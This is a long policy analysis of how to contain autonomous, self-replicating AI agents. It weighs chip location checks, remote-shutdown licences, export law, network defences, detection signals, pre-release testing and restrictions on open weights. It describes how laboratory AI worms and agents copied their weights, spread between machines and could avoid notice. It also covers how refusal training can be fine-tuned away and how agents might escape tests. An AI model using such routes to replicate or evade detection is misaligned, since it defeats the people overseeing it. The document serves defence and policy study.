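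An operator can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested line. Any scheme of this kind therefore has to treat a chip that fails to prove its location as suspect and send someone to check.

Even so, the method can rule out many false locations. In a test on a rented machine, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) compared the true site with 11 false data-centre locations around the world. The measured times excluded nine of the false locations and were consistent with the true one. Telling neighbouring countries apart requires faster replies. Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are about 300 kilometres apart, so a landmark in one can exclude the other only if the reply comes back in less than 2 milliseconds. A worldwide system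 might need 100 to 500 landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each, according to an IAPS estimate in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The total, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, is small compared with the price of the chips.

The method depends on the secret key staying in the chip. If someone extracted it, another device could answer in the chip's place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore calls for stronger physical protection of the key than current chips have.

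Checking a chip's location is only a first step toward containing an agent, because a chip in the right country passes whatever it is running. The checks would also require a register of each chip and its buyer, which is more useful against a self-hosted agent. An investigator who knew which chip an agent was using could use the register to find the chip's owner.

### Licences and remote shutdown

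Some proposals would let an authority stop a chip remotely. The simplest is a command sent over the network, but the operator can defeat it by blocking the message. A renewable licence avoids that problem. The chip would run only while it held a valid licence, a signed message that expires after a set time or amount of computing. To stop an agent, the licensing body would not renew the licence. A chip cut off from the network would also stop when its licence expired.

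This would be the strongest control proposed over hardware the operator owns, because it would work even if the owner refused to cooperate. However, as with expiring credentials, an agent could keep running until the current licence ran out. Very short licences would reduce that delay, but an outage at the licensing body could then halt every data centre that depended on it. The licensing body would also have to know which chip the agent was on. If the agent had moved, refusing the licence would harm only the chip's owner.

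A related idea, the region lock, would stop a chip or slow it down if nobody could confirm its location. IAPS mentions a milder form that would slow only the links between chips until the owner explained the location discrepancy. This would severely hamper a large training cluster but barely affect an agent on a single server.

The proposals differ a good deal in how close they are to use:

| Control | What it does to the chip | State of development |
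|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software | Reports its location and use, and cannot disable it | In use on more than 100,000 chips |
| Timing checks by an outside body | Nothing directly; a failed check prompts an inquiry | Demonstrated on H100s; Avellar and Grunewald think about a year would be enough to implement it |
| Region lock | Slows or stops it | Proposal |
| Renewable licence | Stops it when the licence runs out | Proposal, probably for new chips only |
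| Secure processor that enforces rules on the chip | Whatever the rules require | Proposal; Barnett and colleagues give on-chip controls their lowest grade |

Existing chips are poorly suited to proposals that would stop a chip from working. An owner may try to get around a new restriction by reinstalling older software that lacked it. The H100 appears to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says this protection is probably too weak and that new chips could be necessary. Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. A government that ordered licensed chips now could expect the first around 2029, and the old chips would keep working.

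### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest Congress has come to requiring any of this. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. Eastland reported in the Business Standard that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on December 3, 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but the final text was still to come and both chambers still had to vote.

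The Act does not specifically require location tracking or remote shutdown. Eastland says the version for the defence bill directs the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips sent abroad. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, lets the department choose the method. Either timing checks or periodic inspections of the buyer's site would satisfy it. Supporters have stressed that nothing in the Act should count as requiring a device "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", a clause that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes from an earlier draft. Eastland reports only minimal changes to the bills in the final negotiations.

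The timetable is slow. Under the March text, the department would have a year to require a basic mechanism, two years to study stronger ones, and up to two more to impose them if it chose. Stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until about the end of 2030. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The worry is realistic, since Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly put out dummy servers with copied serial numbers for inspectors to count.

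The Act would do little to contain agents directly. It focuses on which country a chip is in and covers only exported chips, so a machine in Texas falls outside it. An optional provision that lets the department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip could matter more, and Rehman argues that the department should be required to keep this record. It would come close to the register that investigators lack.

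### Chips outside the system

Many chips are already hard to control. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that smugglers brought about 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from tens of thousands to a million. James Petrie, a chip security specialist, says in the same article that the secret key for location checks is already inside Nvidia's chips, so a software update could add the checks to machines now in use. But the owner would have to install the update and leave the chip connected, and an owner who is hiding an agent has good reason not to.

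The lack of controls on consumer graphics cards is a bigger problem for containing agents than for stopping smuggling. American export controls target data-centre chips like the H100, not ordinary gaming cards, but small models can run on gaming cards. Barnett and colleagues hope that chip controls could leave consumer computers alone unless sufficiently advanced models had already spread or dangerous work came to need very little computing power. Every release of stronger open weights brings the first of these conditions closer. Yet they give controls on consumer hardware their lowest grade for readiness, and it is hard to imagine a government inspecting gaming PCs and remaining popular.

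American rules also apply only to chips that depend on American technology, and Huawei and other Chinese makers sell their own AI chips. Transformer described these in 2025 as far behind in quality and scale, but also reported Chinese efforts to triple production within a year. An agent needs only a chip good enough to run its model, so the gap in quality does more to protect the American lead in training than to restrain an agent.

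These checks do not detect stolen computing power. If an agent breaks into a university's servers, the chips are still where they should be and their registered owner is legitimate. A customer check on a hijacked cloud account identifies only the victim.

However, these gaps help some agents more than others. One copy of a modest model can hide on a gaming PC, but thousands of copies of a large model need either many data-centre chips, which somebody has to pay for, or many stolen machines. Chip controls therefore do more to limit how large and capable a population of agents can grow than to prevent an agent from existing at all.

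### Objections from manufacturers and privacy advocates

The chip industry's main public objection is that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately disagreed. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes his summary of their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, but its own software has since made it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least when chip owners cooperate.

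Tracking chips is harder when their owners don't cooperate. Customers install Fleet Intelligence themselves, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location data. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers in opaque, many-layered arrangements and a location means little without that context. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, takes a middle position. It finds timing checks backed by physical inspections the most practical option and expects them to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their shortcomings have had too little attention. That position seems right for agents too, because leads are useful but don't stop anything until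 an inspector follows them up.

Manufacturers also fear losing sales. Nvidia has assured foreign customers that its chips contain no kill switches or back doors, and argues that both are bad ideas. Buyers who suspect otherwise may turn to Huawei, whose chips no American agency could track or license. Supporters answer that verification could help exports, since the American government might allow sales to countries it now distrusts if it could check where the chips went. This is a fair reply on location checks but a much weaker one on remote disabling, because few governments would want their hospitals or armed forces to depend on chips that a foreign authority could turn off. Anyone who stole the licensing body's signing key could also turn the chips off, so the key would be an obvious target for a capable agent.

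Privacy advocates compare chip tracking to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American plan to give the government access to encrypted communications, but the comparison is strained for timing checks. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted by AI Frontiers, replies that a check reveals a chip's rough location but nothing about the data on it or the work it is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a version in which the chip calculates its own position and discloses only that it is in a permitted area. However, a landmark very close to the chip could locate it much more precisely, so how much a check reveals would depend on the number and placement of landmarks.

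Checks on cloud customers are more intrusive. The 2024 draft rule would require companies to store foreign customers' card numbers, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and phone numbers, and the IP address and time of every login. The Center for Democracy and Technology supports the aim, but argues in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that compulsory reports to the government would breach American law on stored communications, and that keeping so much data may breach European law. It asks for less data, shorter storage and no compulsory disclosure without legal process. A cloud company could work within all three limits and still suspend a machine that was attacking somebody, though it would lose some of the history that might lead investigators to the customer's other accounts.

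## The case for defending hosts and networks

Checks on chips and cloud customers miss stolen computing power, but the rightful owner of a hijacked machine is well placed to stop the theft. A hospital, for example, knows that the server holding its X-rays should not be running a language model.

Some security researchers therefore want defenders to concentrate on making machines hard to take over and copies of an agent easy to detect. These defences work no matter who runs the agent, because a patched flaw keeps out self-hosted agents, agents on a provider's API and human intruders alike. Most of the methods are also old. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the right response to AI worms is much like what security staff have long been doing. He adds that even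 misbehaving agents "are going to have a hard time if they're up against hardened ...".

### Patching and its limits

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop it by installing patches that fix the software flaws it exploits. WannaCry, the worm that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, relied on a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

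The laboratory worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* weakens this defence. It uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine, so a patch closes one route and may leave others open. Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the work, points out in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that some weaknesses are not software bugs. No software company can issue a patch for a reused password or a badly configured database.

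Guan and colleagues want organisations to find such weaknesses before attackers do, using the same kind of model. An AI system could run penetration tests (authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems) or feed a program malformed input to see where it breaks. They also recommend automated checks that a reported flaw is real and that its patch works, because a long list of possible problems is little help to staff who can't tell which are urgent. Removing software that a machine doesn't need is simpler and leaves attackers fewer programs to exploit.

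How much patching helps depends on how fast defenders patch compared with how fast the worm spreads. The laboratory worm could use newly published security advisories, including some for flaws disclosed after its model's training data ended. But each target took hundreds of calls to the model, and the worm needed about five days to reach half of the test network. An organisation that installs urgent fixes within a day or two could close many routes during an outbreak. Guan and colleagues expect defenders to have less time to patch as models and hardware improve.

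Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch is available. In October 2026, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The maintainers planned to distribute the fix before announcing the details, but information got out more than six hours early. According to thezvi's *The Hackening* (2026), Amazon reported attacks as early as October 17, four days before the disclosure and before website owners could have installed a fix.

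### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Since some machine will always have an open flaw, defenders also restrict where an intruder can go from it. Segmentation divides a network into zones and sets rules for connections between them. A receptionist's computer may need to reach the booking system and a printer, but not the payroll database or the research server with the graphics cards. "Zero-trust" access goes further and checks the requester's identity and permission on every request, even one from inside the network.

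In Guan and colleagues' test network, every machine could reach every other, and each had at least one exploitable weakness. The network had no antivirus program, active firewall or endpoint detection, which is software that watches a machine for signs of intrusion. They describe the flat layout as a worst case, so their results provide little evidence of how far the worm would spread on a well-divided network.

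Segmentation should be particularly useful against an agent that needs large processors. When the laboratory worm infected a camera or other small device, the device could not run the model, so it sent requests to an infected machine that could. If the network blocks that connection, the small device remains infected but has no model to direct it. Segmentation also keeps an intruder from reaching passwords stored on other machines, and the worm needed such passwords for some of its attacks.

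Limits on outbound traffic apply the same idea to connections that leave the network. A thermostat may need to contact only its maker's server. If the router blocks all its other connections, an agent that takes over the thermostat can't fetch more software or attack machines outside the network. An API-based replicator also loses access to its model, because it can't reach the provider. Programmers' machines are much harder to restrict this way, because programmers download code from all over the internet.

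Matsuoka uses an invented example with two classes of agents to show why links between groups of machines matter. A compromised agent infects on average fewer than one other agent in its own class, so an outbreak confined to either class would die out. Infections that cross between the classes raise the overall growth factor to 1.092 per generation. Isolating the agents and stopping infections from persisting cut the factor to 0.381, so defences can end an outbreak without blocking every infection. An outbreak that began with 100 infected agents would cause about 155 new infections in the fifth generation at the higher rate and fewer than one at the lower. The example concerns agents hijacked by hidden instructions, but the arithmetic applies to any kind of copy.

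Trevor Horwitz, the security chief at TrustNet, says in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools make it harder for a worm to spread through a real network than in a demonstration. He also counts weak segmentation and poor identity controls among the problems companies already know they have. A messy network may slow an agent, but it also makes it easy to overlook a machine that nobody has patched for years.

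### Cheap connected devices

Many of the worst-protected machines are in people's homes. *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that makers of cheap cameras, plugs and streaming boxes often spend little on security, and that some have gone out of business. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who teaches at Harvard, says in Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that phones and computers are safer because their makers keep engineers to write patches. He says the way to patch many home routers is to throw them away and buy new ones.

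Neglected devices used to have some protection because human attackers rarely thought them worth the effort. Papernot cites a corner coffee shop and a rarely used laptop in a basement as examples. An automated attacker can spend time on both and use them to reach more interesting targets.

Anthropic tested small models on cheap devices and published recommendations for manufacturers in October 2026. It wants them to stop shipping devices with default passwords, install updates automatically and support products for longer, according to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*. Britain already bans easily guessed default passwords. Such rules mainly improve new devices, so a camera its manufacturer no longer supports could remain vulnerable until its owner replaces it.

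Anthropic suggests network quarantine for devices that an agent has already taken over. The internet provider tells the customer about the infection and limits the connection to a short list of approved websites. Customers who try to visit any other site see instructions for cleaning the device. Providers did this during the outbreak of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that disrupted much of the internet in 2016, and Engadget reported that it worked well.

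Quarantine suits self-hosted agents because an internet provider can impose it knowing only which connection is misbehaving, without identifying the operator or repairing the device. But quarantine cuts off everyone in the household, including anyone who works from home, so the provider needs good evidence before acting. Schneier objects more broadly that leaving the job to device makers and internet providers lets AI companies avoid responsibility, and would make those companies liable for harm, as the makers of other products are.

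### The signals that replication produces

An agent that copies itself has to find another machine, get in, and start working there. An agent that carries its weights must also move a very large file and start a model server, the program that loads the weights into memory and answers requests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research group Palisade, lists several traces that these steps leave. Anthropic adds another trace, traffic between machines that don't normally communicate.

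| Signal | Who is best placed to see it | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Large file transfer | Network operator or internet provider | Backup, video, a developer's download |
| New model server | Owner of the machine | An employee trying out a model |
| Unusual use of graphics processors | Owner or cloud company | Research, video editing, games |
| One machine probing many others | Network operator | An authorised security scan |
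| Traffic between machines that rarely communicate | Network operator | New business software |

None of these signs proves that an agent is copying itself, but several together are much harder to explain innocently. If an accounts server receives 100 gigabytes overnight, starts a model server and then probes neighbouring machines, the security team shouldn't need to identify the model before disconnecting the server.

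The laboratory worm left further traces, such as new login keys on infected machines and the same stolen credentials in use on several hosts. Guan and colleagues did not try to hide its activity and deliberately left out features that would have made it harder to detect. They warn that a criminal's worm might be harder to recognise, so they treat detection as a supplement to reducing the number of weaknesses.

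Anthropic sees a trade-off that favours defenders, because a worm that spreads quickly produces more traffic and is easier to notice. Slowing it down to make it harder to notice gives owners more time to patch.

### Would anyone notice 119 gigabytes?

The larger model in Palisade's experiments had about 119 gigabytes of weights. Sending them within an hour requires a sustained rate of at least 260 megabits a second, which should stand out on most office networks.

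Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, thinks transfers of this size would expose the agent. Futurism reports that O'Reilly compared sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every hacked machine to "swinging around a ball and chain" in a china shop. O'Reilly also described many of the test environments as "soft jelly" and expected a far less frightening result in a company with "even a medium level of monitoring". Palisade largely concedes the point about the environments. Its target machines had no intrusion detection, endpoint detection or limits on repeated requests, and they stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them.

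Air and colleagues nevertheless doubt that size alone will expose an agent. Organisations that develop AI move large models every day, so they may not notice one more transfer. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent, without any suggestion to do so, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, so a network operator would have seen only a download from a popular site.

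Models are shrinking as well. Palisade's smaller Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded more often than the larger one, with 122 billion. The smaller model's weights would take up about 26 gigabytes at the larger model's numerical precision.

Also, not every infected machine needs the weights. In the laboratory worm, only machines with suitable processors would host a model. Bailey expects a real AI botnet to put a small program on most devices that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* still describes the traffic as very easy to detect, because machines that share the work of running one model must communicate constantly. That reasoning applies well to a model split across many television boxes, but less well to a single server that answers occasional questions from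 small devices.

Even a conspicuous transfer helps defenders only if they react in time. Each replication in Palisade's experiments took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues contrast this with the security firm Mandiant's estimate that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. Defenders could prevent the copy from ever running if an alarm alerted them during the transfer, but not if they only read the log the following week.

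O'Reilly's argument is convincing for an ordinary office, where few machines have any reason to receive a model, but most of those machines couldn't run a large model anyway. The machines that could are often in laboratories and data centres, where such transfers attract the least attention. Volume is also an unreliable clue for home streaming boxes, which routinely download gigabytes of video. Anthropic suggests that internet providers watch for multi-gigabyte downloads to these boxes, but the providers would have to consider the data's source as well as its volume.

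Organisations with many graphics processors may do better to watch for unexpected model servers than for large files. They can keep a list of which models should run on which machines and investigate any model that isn't on it. This catches a copy whether its weights came from a nearby machine or a public website. But the organisation has to know what its staff are running, which many would find difficult.

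### An agent that never spreads

All these signals come from an agent that enters or uses other people's machines. Suppose instead that a man runs an open-weight model as an agent on his gaming computer at home. He downloaded the weights months ago from a public site, as many hobbyists do. The agent reads company websites, then emails small firms, posing as their suppliers and asking them to pay the next invoice into a different bank account. It sends a few dozen emails a day through an ordinary mail service and never tries to enter another computer.

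Patching and segmentation don't affect this agent, because it runs on its operator's own computer and no intrusion takes place. Only the operator can see the model server. His internet provider sees encrypted connections to a mail service and some websites, similar to an ordinary household's traffic. Better monitoring would not solve this problem, because nothing in the traffic itself marks it as an agent's.

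The internet provider can still act on evidence from others. If a victim or the police supply an internet address and a time, the provider can usually work out which customer was using the address, and it can suspend the connection if its contract or the law allows. The mail service handles the messages themselves, so it can collect complaints, filter similar messages and close the account, although the operator may open another.

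The targeted firm has the strongest defence, and it doesn't need to know whether a person or a model wrote the email. An employee can phone the supplier on a number the firm already has. The firm can require two people to approve any change of bank details, and its bank can delay the first payment to a new account. The fraud fails if any of these checks works, even though the agent keeps running.

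A service that such an agent attacks directly can also limit repeated requests, block the address they come from and repair the flaw being exploited. To limit the damage from a successful break-in, Matsuoka recommends protecting the means of recovery separately. If backups require different credentials from the live system, an attacker can't destroy both with one stolen account.

These measures protect one target at a time, and the agent can move on to the next. To protect more than one, investigators have to connect incidents at different organisations. Papernot wants mandatory reporting of security incidents, partly because researchers now depend on whatever AI developers choose to release. If more victims reported incidents, investigators could discover that 50 small frauds came from the same source.

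If investigators find the flat, stopping the agent is easy. Schneier argues that runaway AI can be stopped because it runs on equipment that needs electricity: "Turn the power off and it goes away." That applies much better to one gaming computer than to a worm on thousands of machines in different countries. But somebody first has to recognise the harm and report it, and an agent that only spreads propaganda or helps its operator plan a crime may not give anyone a reason to complain.

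## The case for acting before weights are released

Account checks, chip controls and network defences all deal with an agent that somebody is already running or trying to run. A developer can act earlier, because it holds every copy of a model's weights before release. It can test the model, retrain it, delay its release or keep it on its own servers for good. Once the weights are public, everyone who downloads them makes those choices separately, and nobody can recall the copies.

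*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open weights, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. More than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed the letter, which was published in July.

The loss of control matters most when a developer discovers a fault late. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can retrain it or add monitoring, and every user gets the change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. The operator of a self-hosted agent can choose not to run such monitoring.

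A developer can also lose control of its weights without choosing to release them publicly. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them on a public file-sharing network, and copies kept circulating after Meta sent takedown notices. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats theft of weights as seriously as misuse of a product. For the most dangerous capabilities, it recommends security that could hold off even well-resourced attackers.

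### Tests and staged release

A test of an open-weight model has to measure what the model can do after someone else has modified it. In the self-replication experiments by Air and colleagues, the largest Qwen model refused to take part in 77 of 124 attempts. Anyone who downloads the model can train such refusals away, so before testing, the developer needs to remove them, train the model further in the dangerous skill and give it a good harness.

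Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. That version still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be under its threshold for high risk.

Replication is hard to test because it combines several skills. RepliBench, which Air and colleagues describe, separately tests whether a model can obtain resources, get the weights out, set them up on new machines and stay there. Air and colleagues tested the whole task instead and recorded eight milestones, from finding the target to starting a copy that answers requests. A developer would want both kinds of test, because separate tests show which skill a model lacks, but a model with every skill may still fail to combine them.

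Either kind of test measures only what the model can do with the tools available at the time, and a better harness built a month later may let it do more. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine exactly how large a safety margin to require. A company has to get that margin right before it publishes a model's weights, because afterward it can no longer respond to new test results by tightening its safeguards.

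Staged release reduces that risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by staff, and release to customers, with a safety review before each move. An open-weight developer could sell access through its own API for some months, then publish the weights as a final stage. During those months it could learn how people misuse the model, and software companies could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had unrestricted copies. Waiting could hurt the developer commercially, since a rival might publish something similar in the meantime.

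### Training that is hard to undo

Refusal training teaches a model not to use dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of text, can make it usable again. Developers could instead keep the knowledge out of the weights by removing it from the initial training text.

In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 425*, Clark describes a 2025 test of this idea by EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. The researchers used a language model to list key terms from about 25,000 documents on dangerous biology. They then used a second model, trained on experts' labels, to decide whether to discard each training document that contained more than two of the terms. The filtering took less than one percent of the computing power used for training.

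The resulting models, of about 6.9 billion parameters, lost little general knowledge. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text, meant to restore the missing biology. That is a good result, but the attack took little computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this fine-tuning needs about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. A single H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed would finish in about nine hours. Collecting the text is probably the greater obstacle, since 300 million tokens is more than 200 million words. Clark notes that an attacker with enough data and computing power could still defeat the protection.

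The study covered knowledge of biological threats, not hacking or replication, and the method would probably work less well for those. A biology textbook can leave out how to make a pathogen more dangerous and still be useful to most readers. Hacking uses the same knowledge of servers, networks and passwords that programmers need, and coding is one of the main things customers pay for. Much of replication is ordinary system administration, such as copying files and starting a server. Filtering out all this knowledge would make the model much less useful for legitimate work.

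An agent can also look up information that filtering removed from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. The laboratory worm used new security advisories in much the same way. Filtering is therefore more effective against a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe than against an agent with an internet connection.

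### Taking a model off a public repository

When a released model proves more dangerous than its developer expected, the quickest response is to remove it from the site that hosts it, which is called delisting. Delisting stops new downloads from that site and breaks programs that automatically fetch the model from there, but it doesn't affect existing copies.

Delisting would probably hinder a replicating agent only a little. In most of Palisade's successful runs, the agent copied the weights from the machine it was already on. Delisting would have blocked only the less common downloads from Hugging Face, and only until the agent found another source or copied its own files.

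Preventing an agent from getting weights through Hugging Face could still help defenders, because the agent would have to use a route that a network operator is more likely to notice.

The repository also has to find every version. Users upload compressed and fine-tuned variants of popular models under new names. Software can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. A model may also remain on a site in another country, such as ModelScope, Alibaba's repository in China. Delisting is therefore most useful in the first hours after release, before many people have made copies. Later, it mainly inconveniences researchers and hobbyists who had no reason to save a copy.

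### Replication in the companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a framework that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Neither company currently treats the ability to replicate as a reason in itself to strengthen those safeguards.

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, made autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3, which required stricter security and deployment measures. In October 2024, the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. It explained that the original trigger had been a stopgap while it learned more about the threats, and that replication at the level it had first considered did not require ASL-3. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed replication from the thresholds, according to Air and colleagues.

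The July 2026 version, 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The last covers systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, such as those used inside AI companies, that could carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. An agent copying itself between rented servers would not obviously meet that threshold.

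OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a research category, meaning an area that could pose severe risks but does not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The company said it was still developing threat models and tests for these areas. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI cannot release a model to customers if it reaches the High level in a tracked category, until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Replication no longer delays a release in this way because it is not a tracked category.

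thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly objected to the change. He argued that autonomy was advancing quickly and that RepliBench, published the same week, showed models close to being able to replicate.

The companies' choice is easier to defend if replication does harm only through what the copies do afterward. Hacking is still a tracked category, and an agent must be good at hacking to spread by breaking into machines. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 Astra became the first of its models to reach the Critical level for hacking. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

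But a hacking threshold is a poor substitute for a replication threshold when an agent rents its servers or breaks into badly protected ones. It also doesn't account for how replication worsens other dangers, because a fraud or an attack is much harder to stop when defenders have to find every copy of the agent. These seem good reasons to track replication separately, at least for models whose weights a company plans to publish.

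OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal compliance document separate from its Preparedness Framework, lists loss of control as a risk, including the inability to shut down a model. In August 2026, OpenAI also said it would develop the Preparedness Framework further. But both companies' frameworks bind only the company that wrote them, and the best open-weight models come from other developers.

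### The dispute over restricting open weights

The argument over open weights became heated in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Two days later, OpenAI was among the signatories of the open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

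The most practical argument against restriction is that Chinese developers dominate open-weight models, so an American ban on publishing weights would leave many of the strongest ones available to download. The benefit of withholding a model depends on how far ahead it is of the best model already public. If the lead is three months, withholding the weights may delay public access to similar abilities by only about three months. The argument is weaker for a model with abilities that no open-weight model is close to matching.

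Open models also help defenders. The letter's signatories, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, argue that when attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to find flaws and simulate attacks. Open-weight models also let a hospital run AI on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate uses.

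A closed provider could serve some of these defenders by relaxing its safeguards for customers it trusts, as Anthropic does. But the provider then decides who counts as a defender, which raises the objection about power. The signatories warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure, and that outsiders might not detect a breach or a fault in one. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, says restrictions may favour large AI companies without keeping advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. Both sides have commercial interests, so these don't settle the matter. Closed labs would gain from limits on their open rivals, while Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

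Dean Ball goes further in Hyperdimensional, arguing that self-sovereign agents are inevitable, so banning open source would not prevent them, and that it is plausible to want more open-weight models for self-defence. Such agents might escape during a company's tests or break out of a commercial deployment, and a ban on open weights would stop neither. People might also release them deliberately, and Ball says he has met some who intend to, including some who are well resourced.

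Ball makes a good case that a ban would not prevent such agents forever, but restrictions could still affect how soon the agents appear, how many there are and how capable they are. The people Ball met would presumably find their project harder if the only weights they could download were a year or two out of date. A delay would also give owners time to patch their machines, though only if Chinese developers held back too.

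### Anthropic's position

Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. In July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated one and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also opposed a reported proposal to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, because attacks are unlikely to come from legitimate American businesses.

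Amodei thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk, since developers can't monitor their use or withdraw them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, covering cyberattacks, biology and alignment. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

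His main disagreement with the letter is over defence. He thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and gives biology as an example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccination campaign takes years. Software defenders can move faster, but GLM-5.3's ability to attack Firefox before users received their updates shows that they can also be too slow.

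With mandatory testing, policymakers would not have to decide in advance whether openness is good or bad. But Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks a shared interest in preventing biological attacks might make that possible. Testing would also need an agreed response when a model fails. If a regulator could forbid the release of a model that failed, the policy would in effect ban the most dangerous open-weight models, but not open weights in general.

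### The law in late 2026

American federal law does not require a developer to test a model or obtain a licence before publishing its weights. Export rules generally exempt technology that is already public. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed weights while exempting open ones, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on a new frontier model by the time they release it, but does not let the state forbid the release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for federal legislation with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.

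China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, govern services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do not apply to a developer that only publishes weights.

The European Union has the strictest requirements of the three. Its AI Act exempts many open-source models from paperwork, but not those that pose "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers that offer such a model in the EU must test it, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents, wherever they are based. The Act's preamble lists self-replication among the risks to consider, while the two American companies' thresholds no longer include it.

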